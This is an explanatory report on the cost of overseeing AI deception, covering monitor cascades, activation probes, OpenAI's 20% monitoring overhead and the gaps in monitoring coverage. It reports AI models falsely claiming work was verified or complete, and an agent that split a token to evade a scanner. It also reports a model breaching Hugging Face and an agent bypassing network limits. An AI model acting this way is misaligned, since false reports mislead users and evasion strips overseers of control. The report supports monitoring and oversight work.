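# What it costs to monitor AI systems for deception, and who pays

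## What honesty oversight is and what makes up its cost

Honesty oversight is the work of detecting, discouraging and investigating deception by AI models. Most of these models are large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text of their own. Many now work as agents, meaning that a person sets a goal and the model runs commands, edits files or searches the web, then reports what it did. People who rely on these reports rarely follow each step, so a false report can go unnoticed unless someone checks it.

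To check a model for deception, developers pay people to judge sample answers during training, run other models to read its work once it is in use, and employ staff to investigate suspicious cases. Other people bear losses that don't appear in a developer's accounts, such as when a customer loses an afternoon to a false report or a stranger is harmed by a decision based on one. How much monitoring costs depends first of all on what counts as deception.

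### Deception and honest error

A model deceives someone when its output or conduct leads them to believe something that its own information or reasoning indicates is false. For example, a coding agent deceives a developer if it says that a program passed its tests when the agent's own log records a failure. If the log had recorded a pass and the program later broke on a case that no test covered, the report would have been an honest mistake. The developer may end up with the same broken program in both cases, but only in the first did the agent have information that contradicted its report when it wrote it.

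Researchers draw roughly this line, though their wording varies. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a test set of 1,532 paired tasks, tests for a gap between what an agent expresses and either the information available to it or the actual state of its environment. Its example is an agent that claims a download succeeded after its tool reported that the file does not exist. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) uses a stricter definition, which requires a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief "that the LLM itself considers false". *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates a definition by Ward and colleagues, under which S deceives T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision or action, T believes the proposition and it is false, and S does not believe it. An omission, or a true statement chosen to mislead, can count as deception under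 that definition.

Nobody can inspect a model's intentions directly, so researchers judge deception from what they can observe, and their criteria differ. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, count a response as deceptive when the preceding conversation directly contradicts it. The judging instructions in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) require more than a contradiction, since a typo or a mixed-up option label might explain it, and they exclude ordinary errors of fact and reasoning. Checking only for contradictions is cheap to automate but counts some honest mistakes as deception. Requiring evidence of an attempt to mislead avoids counting those mistakes, but each case needs a closer reading.

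Some real cases are clearly deception, some clearly are not, and others are hard to classify. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published a clear case of deception from its internal use of a model named GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the company's monitor, the model updated a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, "even though it knew it had not". *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a less clear case. An agent filtered the output of a code checker down to one summary line, which showed only that the check had run, and then reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error. Carelessness would explain the false report about as well as deceit would.

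Yang and colleagues call a claim unfaithful when the agent's own records contradict it or fail to support it. They found at least one such claim in 162 of 435 work reports (37.24%). This figure includes plain error, so it is not a rate of deception. The reports also come from developers who had opted into logging their sessions in public repositories.

Omissions raise a similar difficulty. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, in which the agent either claimed a complete review despite contrary evidence in its own context or didn't disclose the gap. The false claims are plainly deception, and the undisclosed gaps seem to be too when a reader would naturally assume the review was complete.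 But to detect an undisclosed gap, a monitor needs information about what the task required.

### Training, inference and what a monitor can read

After a language model learns to continue text, labellers compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and can then score new answers. In reinforcement learning, the main model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some methods skip the reward model and train on the labels directly.

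Training of this kind reinforces whatever labellers prefer, which can include lies they fail to recognise. Cundy and Gleave assume in their experiment that a labeller who misses a lie will choose it over the truthful answer about 73% of the time. An expert label, made by someone able to spot the lie, removes the reward for lying but costs more than a cheap label, which comes from a person or program that the lie can fool.

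For tasks with a checkable result, such as a mathematics problem, developers can reward the result. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that pure outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a correct output regardless of how the model reached it. A model can still earn reward through deception if the check is shallow. Yang and colleagues warn that an evaluator that credits a stated accomplishment without examining the records behind it rewards the model for what it reported rather than what it did.

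Inference means running a model to produce output, whether for a customer or for practice during reinforcement learning. Every token (a word or piece of a word) takes computation, so the cost of inference rises with use. Many monitors are language models, so running them on another model's work adds more inference.

A monitor is any automated system that reads a model's activity and flags suspected deception or other misconduct. It has up to four kinds of material to work with:

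- outputs, meaning the text that the user receives;
- tool actions, such as the commands an agent runs and the results that come back;
- the chain of thought, which is the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts;
- activations, the numbers inside the model while it runs, which a small classifier known as a probe can read.

What a monitor reads matters for detecting deception, because the evidence often lies in a mismatch between two parts of a model's record, such as its reasoning and its final answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol would sometimes recognise in its reasoning that its tools were unavailable, plan to be open about it, and then present unverified work as complete in the final answer. A monitor that reads only the chain of thought would miss that misleading answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a later model, warns that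 some honest mistakes are hard to distinguish from strategic misconduct from actions alone. The company's production monitor for Astra therefore reads the inputs, reasoning, actions and outputs together, which increases the amount of text it must process per session. The record still has gaps, because a model can do some of its reasoning without writing it down.

### The items on the bill

Oversight begins in training and continues as long as a model is in use. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes three jobs: auditing models before deployment, monitoring them during use, and investigating incidents. Each job uses some mix of the same inputs.

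Labels are the main cost in training. Developers also need them to build and test monitors, because a lie detector has to learn from examples that someone has verified as true or false. Running the monitors adds a compute cost for every session, and human review adds a cost for every flag that reaches a person.

Delay is harder to price. A developer can hold an agent's action until the monitor clears it, which slows the user down, or run the monitor alongside the agent and accept that some harm will happen before anyone intervenes. OpenAI chose to run its external monitor for Astra alongside the agent. Flags on activity inside the company can be more disruptive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which the most urgent alerts page the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the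 alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A false alarm can therefore halt a training run as well as waste an hour of staff time.

The last item is the capability or training time a developer gives up. Korbak and colleagues suggest that a developer whose model becomes harder to monitor during training might go back to an earlier version, losing what the later training had added. In 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring. The pause was a response to security risks generally, so only an unknown part of the lost training time can be attributed to honesty oversight.

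### A formula for the running cost

Two of these items, monitoring compute and human review, grow directly with traffic. Their sum over any period is

N(m + f h)

where N is the number of sessions, m the cost of monitoring compute per session, f the share of sessions that the monitor flags for a person to read, and h the cost of one human review. The formula leaves out labels, delay and forgone capability. Where a developer uses a cascade, in which a cheap monitor passes doubtful cases to a costlier one, m is the average across all sessions and f counts only the flags that survive to the end.

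The flagged share has two sources. Let b be the share of sessions that are deceptive. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of deceptive sessions that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest sessions that it flags by mistake. Then

f = b TPR + (1 − b) FPR

*AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for detecting falsified reports by replaying agents' sessions through a second model and reading that model's activations. With the threshold set for a 2% false positive rate, the probe caught 56.8% of the falsified sessions. With it set for 1%, the probe caught 18.9%.

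For illustration, suppose that 1,000 of a million sessions are deceptive, monitoring costs 5 cents a session and each review costs $10. At the 2% setting, the monitor flags about 20,500 sessions, of which 568 are deceptive. Compute costs $50,000 and review about $205,000. At the 1% setting, review costs about half as much, $102,000, but the monitor catches only 189 of the 1,000 deceptive sessions, a third as many as at the 2% setting.

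The example probably understates how many honest sessions the probe would flag. *AgentDecept* calibrated its false positive rate on single turns of a conversation, but the formula uses rates per session. If each of 20 honest turns had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, and one alarm were enough to flag the session, about a third of honest sessions would go to review.

Nobody outside the developers knows b for ordinary traffic, and it is unlikely to be fixed for a given model. Xu and colleagues judged GPT-5.6 Sol deceptive in 2.2% of tool-use tasks under neutral instructions and in 36.8% once they added pressure, incentives, opportunities to cheat or conflicting goals. They built these tasks to test for deception, so neither number is an estimate of b in real use.

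The flagged share also depends on which flags a developer thinks are worth a person's time. OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on 54,218 internal coding tasks and graded the results for misconduct on a scale from 0 to 4. 34 tasks (0.063%) received a flag at level 3 or above, and 13.62% received one at level 1 or 2. Sending every flag to a reviewer would mean more than 7,000 reviews instead of 34. OpenAI gives overstated confidence and overclaimed success as typical low-severity cases, so reviewing only severe flags would leave most reports of these honesty problems unread.

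### Who is in the chain, and what evidence exists

The costs fall on several parties, and one company may play more than one role. OpenAI, for instance, both trains models and sells products built on them.

- Labelling firms and their workers supply the judgements on which developers train models and detectors.
- Developers train the models and usually run the monitors.
- Cloud hosts rent out the processors, so a developer's monitoring compute may be a host's revenue.
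- Deployers build a model into a product or use it in their business. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for these customers, tells them to stop further actions when the monitor blocks a request, keep the records, and have a responsible person compare what the agent did with what it was meant to do.
- End users deal with the lies and errors that get through. In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, users sent an average of 4.3 more messages to sort out a disputed report, and the logs show the agent spending 12.71 minutes on replies and commands. The study did not measure the user's own labour.
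- Outsiders neither buy nor use the model but may be harmed by it, as readers of that research draft would have been had the false claim reached publication.

Evidence on what each party pays is uneven. Developers' disclosures describe real systems, but the developers choose what to disclose. In controlled experiments, researchers can know which answers are lies, usually because they planted them, but the setting is artificial. Labels and computing time have market prices. Case records show what happened after particular failures, economic theory predicts how firms respond to competition, and statutes and contracts establish who owes what to whom.

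No published figure appears to separate the cost of overseeing deception from that of overseeing other misconduct. OpenAI puts its monitoring overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, but that figure also includes monitoring for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, and the company does not break it down. Any breakdown of the compute would be partly arbitrary, since a single reading of a session can check for deception and all these other kinds of misconduct at once. Human review would be easier to divide, because reviewers could record the kind of misconduct each flag concerned and how long it took to resolve.

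## What developers report about running monitors

OpenAI published its 20% estimate on August 18, 2026, a few weeks after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a code-hosting firm. The estimate is a share of the compute being monitored, so the bill can be small or very large depending on how much of the company's work the monitors cover.

### The August 2026 disclosure

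The system OpenAI described is a cascade that starts with activation classifiers, a kind of probe, which run on every token the model produces. When a classifier detects a possible problem, it passes the case to an automated investigator, and the case can then move up to more capable investigators that use more compute. The investigators examine the agent's tool actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity.

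OpenAI did not report how the 20% is split between these stages. A probe is small and reads numbers that the model has already computed, so the investigators probably account for most of the 20%. Suppose the classifiers add 1% and the investigators add 19%. If investigating a session takes as much compute as the session did, the classifiers must escalate about 19 sessions in every 100. If it takes ten times as much, they must escalate about two. A developer in the first case would save the most compute by making its classifiers more selective, while one in the second might do better with an investigator that uses less compute.

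OpenAI's disclosure describes two separate 30-minute limits. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the alert gets the highest priority, and staff have 30 minutes from the alert to rule out a false alarm. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after the system first detects a problem, plus any time the classifiers took to detect it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, counts the first 30 minutes from the concerning activity itself, which would be a stricter target than OpenAI's.

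OpenAI requires this monitoring for two groups of workloads:

- all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or more so;
- all inference with tools on Astra, including use outside training and evaluation. OpenAI added this requirement after it concluded on August 7 that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities.

Press accounts described both groups as larger than they are. Constantin omits the condition about tools when describing reinforcement learning, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* omits it when describing Astra. The condition matters for honesty oversight because a model does not need tools to lie. The August requirement would not have covered a knowingly false answer from Astra in a plain text conversation.

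### Monitoring OpenAI's own coding agents

OpenAI was already monitoring much of its internal work before August. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, described a system that had been running for five months by March. It used GPT-5.4 Thinking, then OpenAI's strongest model, to read each full session, including the chain of thought, the tool calls and their results. The system did not cover less than 0.1% of the traffic, mainly in custom or local setups. The monitor reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end, gave it a category and a severity level, and sent suspicious cases to staff.

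Over those five months the monitor processed tens of millions of trajectories. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare cases such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, and many of these came from employees deliberately testing the system.

If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, staff received at most one moderate alert for every 20,000 trajectories, or about seven a day. At the illustrative prices used earlier (5 cents of monitoring compute per session and $10 per review), reading 20 million sessions would cost $1 million and reviewing 1,000 alerts would cost $10,000. A security team's investigation surely costs more than $10, but these reviews would cost as much as the compute only if they averaged $1,000 each.

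The low number of alerts is weak evidence that the agents rarely misled anyone. OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed in ordinary traffic. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, but people had already noticed those cases. Many false reports by the agents might also fall below moderate severity, as overclaimed success typically did when OpenAI later graded Astra's conduct.

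For three weeks from July 21, an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked inside OpenAI with access to its code and its monitors' configuration. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that METR estimated 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. For agents that reached OpenAI's stronger models through its programming interface instead, the estimate was only 75% to 94%, with substantial uncertainty in both directions. These figures describe the monitoring system up to July 21. *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that OpenAI was expanding the system at the time and that the exercise did not establish the expanded system's coverage.

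METR's estimate implies that 0.8% of Codex traffic is unmonitored, at least eight times the share that OpenAI gave in March. The system may have changed between the two dates, and METR may have counted differently. The gap in other traffic matters more for estimating costs. A developer can monitor almost all of one product's traffic while up to a quarter of similar work elsewhere in the company goes unmonitored, and extending the monitors to that work would increase costs.

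OpenAI built another monitor for a model that works alone for hours or days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a session in which a scanner blocked the model because it detected an authentication token. The model split the token into two fragments, disguised them and reassembled them while the program ran, so that the scanner never detected the complete token. Because each step could look acceptable on its own, the new monitor checks the whole sequence of actions instead of one at a time.

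Following a whole trajectory can be expensive. If a monitor rereads the full history after every step, then over n steps of equal length it processes

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

steps' worth of text. For a session of 100 steps, that is 5,050 steps instead of 100. A developer can avoid much of this by storing earlier computation or by checking only at intervals, though a monitor that checks less often will also intervene later.

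One OpenAI monitor can pause a session and ask the employee using the model to look more closely. If the alarm was false, the employee lets the model continue. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. A false alarm delays the employee's work, and a figure for monitoring compute would not include that delay.

### Wider coverage since August

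In August OpenAI promised to publish more about its monitoring system, and on October 29 it published *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). OpenAI now numbers the stages of its cascade, starting with activation probes as layer 0, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and then a human response. It also tests the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. This testing takes additional compute and staff time.

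In August, OpenAI's monitoring requirement for models other than Astra covered only reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools. Coverage had widened by November 18, the date of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a Japanese news report on that document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI monitors its frontier models in most settings inside and outside the company, and in all internal use with tools. The same report also describes a broader scope, in which monitoring of research and staff use covers all frontier-model inference.

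"Most settings" cannot be converted into a share of compute, because one setting may use thousands of times as much as another. As an example of a large research workload, OpenAI cited a group of 10,000 agents that it ran on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. At an overhead of 20%, monitoring a group that size would take as much compute as running 2,000 more agents.

The report also describes an incident on September 20, when an agent in a training task got around its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. That delay did not necessarily break the August rule, which applies only to alerts of the highest priority. OpenAI has since introduced a central system, Control Room, that can cut off a research job's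 model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This shortens the last step, but someone must still decide to give the order, and in September most of the delay came after a person had begun the review.

Other developers run monitors too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has built separate safety classifiers for its frontier models, according to the essay *rogue ai agents is surface level monitoring enough*. The Next Web reported that in August the company cited a 186-page risk report to argue that its safeguards were strong enough for it to continue without a pause. OpenAI's 20% figure is not a reliable estimate for Anthropic or for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, because overhead depends on how often the first stage escalates and on how large the investigating model is compared with the model it watches. Companies can make very different choices on both.

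### From a percentage to dollars

If monitoring uses 20% as much compute as the model it monitors, every $1 billion spent on monitored inference adds $200 million for monitoring, a cost that OpenAI says it will not pass on to customers. This assumes that a unit of compute costs the same whether it runs the model or the monitor. Monitoring would cost less if it ran on older processors or on ones that would otherwise be idle.

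A company-wide figure also depends on the share of the company's inference that the monitors cover, which OpenAI did not disclose in August. The table shows what 20% would mean for a hypothetical developer that spends $10 billion a year on inference before monitoring.

| Share of inference monitored | Monitored inference | Cost of monitoring compute | Increase in total inference spending |
|---|---|---|---|
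| 10% | $1 billion | $200 million | 2% |
| 50% | $5 billion | $1 billion | 10% |
| All | $10 billion | $2 billion | 20% |

The disclosure is consistent with any row of the table. Even in the last row, monitoring takes $2 billion of the developer's $12 billion total spending, or a sixth, so Constantin overstates the overhead by calling it "a fifth of the machine".

A developer that is short of processors may be unable to buy extra compute for monitoring and have to do less work instead. Processors that could run 100 units of unmonitored inference can run only about 83 if monitoring adds 0.2 units of compute to each. If inference limits the speed of a training run, a ten-week run takes twelve weeks. The developer then loses the value of those two weeks, which could be more or less than the price of the extra compute.

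The 20% is also a share of inference compute only, and reinforcement learning uses more compute to adjust the model's weights. If generating answers took 70% of the compute in a run, monitoring would add 14% to the run's cost. The August requirement adds nothing to the cost of the earlier training stage, in which the model learns to continue text, because no agent uses tools in that stage.

OpenAI warned that the overhead "varies substantially across training and evaluation workloads", but it did not publish a range. The average overhead can change with the mix of workloads, even if the monitors stay the same. For example, if half of the monitored compute had an overhead of 10% and half had one of 30%, the average would be 20%. If the work with the higher overhead grew to three quarters of the total, the average would rise to 25%. The estimate is from August, and OpenAI has since begun monitoring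 more work, which could have a higher or lower overhead.

### How much of it is for honesty

OpenAI's investigators look for a list of behaviours ranging from unauthorised access to attempts to defeat safeguards. The list does not include false reports of finished work, though a model might lie in order to defeat a safeguard. The model that split the authentication token to get past the scanner broke a security rule, but it did not deceive its user, because it said openly what it was doing. An agent that invents a test result may lie to its user without touching anything it was told to leave alone.

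A developer that already monitors for security could also instruct its investigators to check for dishonesty, which would add little compute for sessions they were going to read anyway. But the investigators read only the sessions that classifiers escalate, and a classifier built to detect intrusions might miss a fabricated test result. To catch such cases, the developer would also need a classifier for deception, which would escalate more sessions. If it escalated 5 more sessions in every 100, and each investigation used as much compute as the session itself, the overhead would rise from 20% to 25%.

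A developer that monitors only for deception, however, would have to pay for the whole cascade, and its overhead might approach or exceed 20%. Honesty oversight could therefore account for a small fraction of each $200 million or nearly all of it, depending on whether the developer would have paid for the security monitoring anyway.

The 20% also excludes the cost of making models more honest. OpenAI wrote in August that it was applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of training for its most capable models, including training them to be more honest about their actions and limitations. It gave no cost for this work. It also wrote that securing its research environments had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but didn't give an amount.

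Staff costs are missing too. Three teams answer OpenAI's most urgent alerts. Keeping one person from each team on duty at all hours would take about 13 full-time employees, since a week has 168 hours and a working week about 40. At an assumed $500,000 a year each, they would cost $6.5 million a year. This is small next to $200 million, but it covers only the people who answer the alerts. The engineers who build and test the monitors would add to the cost, as would the researchers who have to wait while a job is paused.

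## Experiments on cheaper monitors: compute and latency

OpenAI's 20% overhead is far below the cost of having a second model of similar ability read everything. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that such a monitor could double the cost of running the model. Using a smaller model costs less. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) reports that screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, adds about 25% to inference costs.

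Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early monitoring system in which one classifier screened users' prompts for requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and another screened the model's outputs for such help. Together they increased compute by 23.7% over the unguarded model. Developers have since reduced the added compute by reusing numbers that the monitored model has already computed, and by running the more compute-intensive classifier only on doubtful cases. Most of the experiments concern misuse, in which a user seeks help with a weapon or a cyberattack, so their results apply only partly to deception.

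### How a linear probe works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, its activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two activations are 2 and −1, the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and b is −1, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and p is about 0.82. If the developer has set the threshold at 0.9, the probe raises no flag.

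To train the probe, the developer runs labelled examples through the model, records the activations, and adjusts w and b, leaving the model unchanged, until p is high for the bad examples and low for the good ones.

A probe performs one multiplication and one addition per activation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) works through the case of a model with 27 billion parameters, 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A probe on every layer needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. By the rule of thumb of two operations per parameter, a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. The monitored model itself uses about 54 billion, so the probe adds less than 0.001%.

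McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that probes use about a millionth of the compute of language-model monitors of similar accuracy. The estimate excludes the compute that produces the activations, which is reasonable for a developer running its own model. A deployer that buys access to a model usually receives only text, so to get activations it would have to run the session through a second model, as *AgentDecept* did, and pay for that model's compute.

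A score for a single token is noisy, so developers usually combine the scores of many tokens. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues average over 16 tokens during training and keep a running average when the probe is in use, which requires storing only one number between tokens. Their labels apply to a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin innocently. Their training method therefore gives the most weight to the tokens the probe scores highest, so it hardly penalises the probe for giving an innocent opening a low score.

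The way a probe combines its scores matters even more for long texts. Kramár and colleagues trained probes only on short prompts, then tested them on cyberattack requests buried in very long ones. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of these attacks, because the harmless text outweighed the request in the average. A more complex probe that scored each prompt by its most suspicious short stretch missed 3%. Training on long prompts also worked, but it increased the cost of training 22-fold. An agent's session can be just as long, with the lie in a single sentence of the final report, so a probe for deception would need a similar design.

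### What a cascade costs

In the formula for running cost, N(m + f h), m is the cost of monitoring compute per session. Suppose that the first stage of a cascade costs m1 and reads every session, while the second costs m2 and reads only the share e that the first stage escalates. Then

m = m1 + e m2

If a full reader uses as much compute as the inference it reads, and it reads 8% of sessions, the overhead is about 8% plus the tiny amount a probe uses. Reading every session would add 100%. If the first stage of a cascade uses m1 per session, the second uses m2, and a share e of sessions reaches the second stage, the cascade saves compute whenever m1 is less than (1 − e) m2, the compute for the second-stage readings it avoids.

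If the first stage is a probe, m1 is close to zero and the cost is nearly proportional to e. If it is a language model, the developer must pay m1 even when nothing is escalated. Anthropic has built both kinds. The table shows how Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare four systems for blocking jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safeguards.

| System | Compute overhead (previous generation = 100) | Refusals on production traffic | Serious vulnerabilities per 100,000 attack attempts |
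|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: separate prompt and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 1.87 |
| One classifier reading prompt and response together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.89 |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.88 |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.51 |

The cascade formula explains most of the drop between the last two rows. In the cascade of two language models, the first model uses about a third as much compute as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic. Taking m2 as 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share Anthropic's researchers report. In the last system, a probe replaces the first model and escalates 5.5% of traffic. The total falls to about 0.055, an eightfold reduction, which is roughly what they report.

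The headline saving of more than 40-fold is for the last row relative to the second, the design that used the most compute. Part of that saving came from a newer second-stage classifier, which cut compute threefold by itself, and not from cascades. The conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives a saving of 5.4-fold because it describes the third system.

The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the previous generation's overhead, not the percentage added to inference. If the previous generation added 23.7%, the new system would add about 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of roughly 1% for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0. The same classifier would add a larger percentage to a model that uses less compute.

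The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic ran the new system silently on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic and found that it would have refused 0.05% of queries. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the 0.38% it reported for the first system. But that 0.38% was an increase over the unguarded model, and it was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third, and the cascade without a probe refused even fewer queries than the new system.

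The cheaper system does not seem easier to attack. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. The rates for the three newer systems are based on two, five and one vulnerabilities respectively, which is too few to rank the systems with confidence.

### How much the first stage can settle

Since e determines most of the cost, monitoring costs less when a probe can decide more cases alone. Google DeepMind's cascade uses two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. Only prompts that score in between go to a language model.

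Kramár and colleagues found that a probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about 1/50 of its cost. They weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence is much stronger for the saving than for the gain in accuracy.

Separately, their cascade sent 8% of prompts to a language model. By the formula, this should cost about 1/12 as much as sending every prompt, if the escalated prompts were of average length. To reach 1/50, the cascade would have to escalate about 2% of prompts, or escalate prompts that are shorter than average. Length could make a large difference, because the test prompts ranged from under 10,000 tokens to more than 900,000. So a developer budgeting for a cascade should measure e as a share of the text rather than of the number of prompts.

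McKenzie and colleagues found a smaller saving, of two- to threefold. To detect high-stakes conversations, in which a model's answer could lead to significant harm, they sent the cases with middling probe scores to a language model. In one combination, sending 40% of cases to a model with 8 billion parameters worked as well as running that model on every case. Half of the conversations in their test sets were high-stakes. In ordinary traffic, where nearly everything is harmless, a probe might be able to dismiss a much larger share.

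A developer can also use more compute to improve the first stage. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried retraining a copy of the monitored model's last layer as a classifier, which reuses the computation of all the earlier layers. Because Anthropic keeps its models' architecture confidential, they give only illustrative compute figures: 0.1% of the monitored model's compute for a linear probe and 4.25% for one retrained layer. The retrained layer did slightly better than a separate classifier using 25%. The probe's accuracy fell between those of classifiers using 2% and 9%.

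With either a probe or a retrained layer as the first stage and a full-size model as the second, the cascade used less than a tenth of the compute of the full-size model alone, with little loss of accuracy. The probe is the better first stage when compute is limited. If a developer accepts a 5% compute overhead and the second stage uses as much compute as the model it monitors, a probe leaves enough to escalate 4.9% of inputs, while a retrained layer leaves enough for only 0.75%.

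Monitoring also costs less if the monitor reads only part of a session. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compares probes with language-model monitors on agents that sabotage their tasks. In one of its two test settings, the probes covered every step, but the researchers had the outside language models score only every fourth step and the last one to save money. This cuts the cost of a language-model monitor to about a quarter, but a brief deception may fall in a step it skips.

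### The cost on real processors

Counting operations understates a probe's overhead, because capturing activations and scheduling the probe also take processor time. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a 501-billion-parameter model that belongs to their employer, Reflection AI, and ran on four graphics processors (GPUs). Their probe has about 350,000 parameters and carries a summary of the earlier text from one token to the next. Users received each token only after the probe had scored it.

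When the probe shared a GPU with the model and 64 people were using the system at once, output fell by 4.8%. The median wait for the first token rose by about a third, from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to a fifth GPU reduced the output loss to 0.6%.

The fifth GPU makes the model faster but the service more expensive. Five GPUs now produce 99.4% of what four produced before, so output per GPU falls by about 20%. A developer short of processors does better to run the monitor and the model on the same GPUs, unless one extra GPU can score the output of several copies of the model.

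Adding more probes to a system that already captures activations seems to take very little extra compute. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) ran 1,000 small classifiers at once inside vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, and kept 97–98% of the original output. Each classifier applies a few logical rules to about four features of the activations, so larger probes would need more compute. Still, a developer that already runs probes for misuse could probably add one for deception without noticeably increasing first-stage compute, though the extra escalations would raise the total cost.

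### Inline and asynchronous monitors

A monitor that uses little compute can still slow the user down. An inline monitor has to finish its check before the model generates the next token. An asynchronous monitor avoids that delay by running alongside the model, but it may intervene too late.

Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, gives a simple formula for the delay that inline probes add to each token:

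added delay = number of readings × (time to copy the activations + time to run the probe)

In Khatri's test, eight inline probes took about 0.16 milliseconds each. Together they added 1.28 milliseconds, or 2.7%, to a step of about 47 milliseconds. The effect on overall speed was too small to distinguish from the variation of about 5% between runs.

This test ran GPT-2, a model with only 124 million parameters, on a laptop's CPU. A GPU takes much less time per step, so the same probe time would add a larger percentage to each step. For example, a 1.28-millisecond probe would add 13% to a 10-millisecond step. The measurements by Alfano and colleagues are a better guide to the delay in a large commercial service.

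Asynchronous monitors can also slow a model down if they can't keep up. Khatri tested a deliberately slow probe that took 100 milliseconds per reading, about twice as long as the model took to produce a token. The readings waited in a queue with room for four. When Khatri set the queue to discard readings once it was full, the model kept its normal speed, but the probe missed about half of the 1,008 readings. Making the model wait for space in the queue instead let the probe process every reading, but cut output by 53%, from 21.3 to 9.9 tokens per second.

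A developer who puts a time limit on an inline monitor must decide what happens when it expires. The developer can let the model continue, leaving some of its output unchecked, or stop it, which means users with honest sessions lose their answers. The problem is worse on a busy server, which processes many users' requests together in each step. In Khatri's version for vLLM, waiting for one user's probe delays everyone in the batch, and a command to stop a request takes effect only after at least one more token.

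A cascade concentrates the delay on a few users. If the second stage takes 20 seconds and reads 5.5% of sessions, the average delay is 1.1 seconds, but about one user in 18 waits the full 20 seconds and the rest hardly wait. Most of those who wait will have done nothing wrong. In Anthropic's test, the system would have refused only about one in 110 of the queries the probe escalated.

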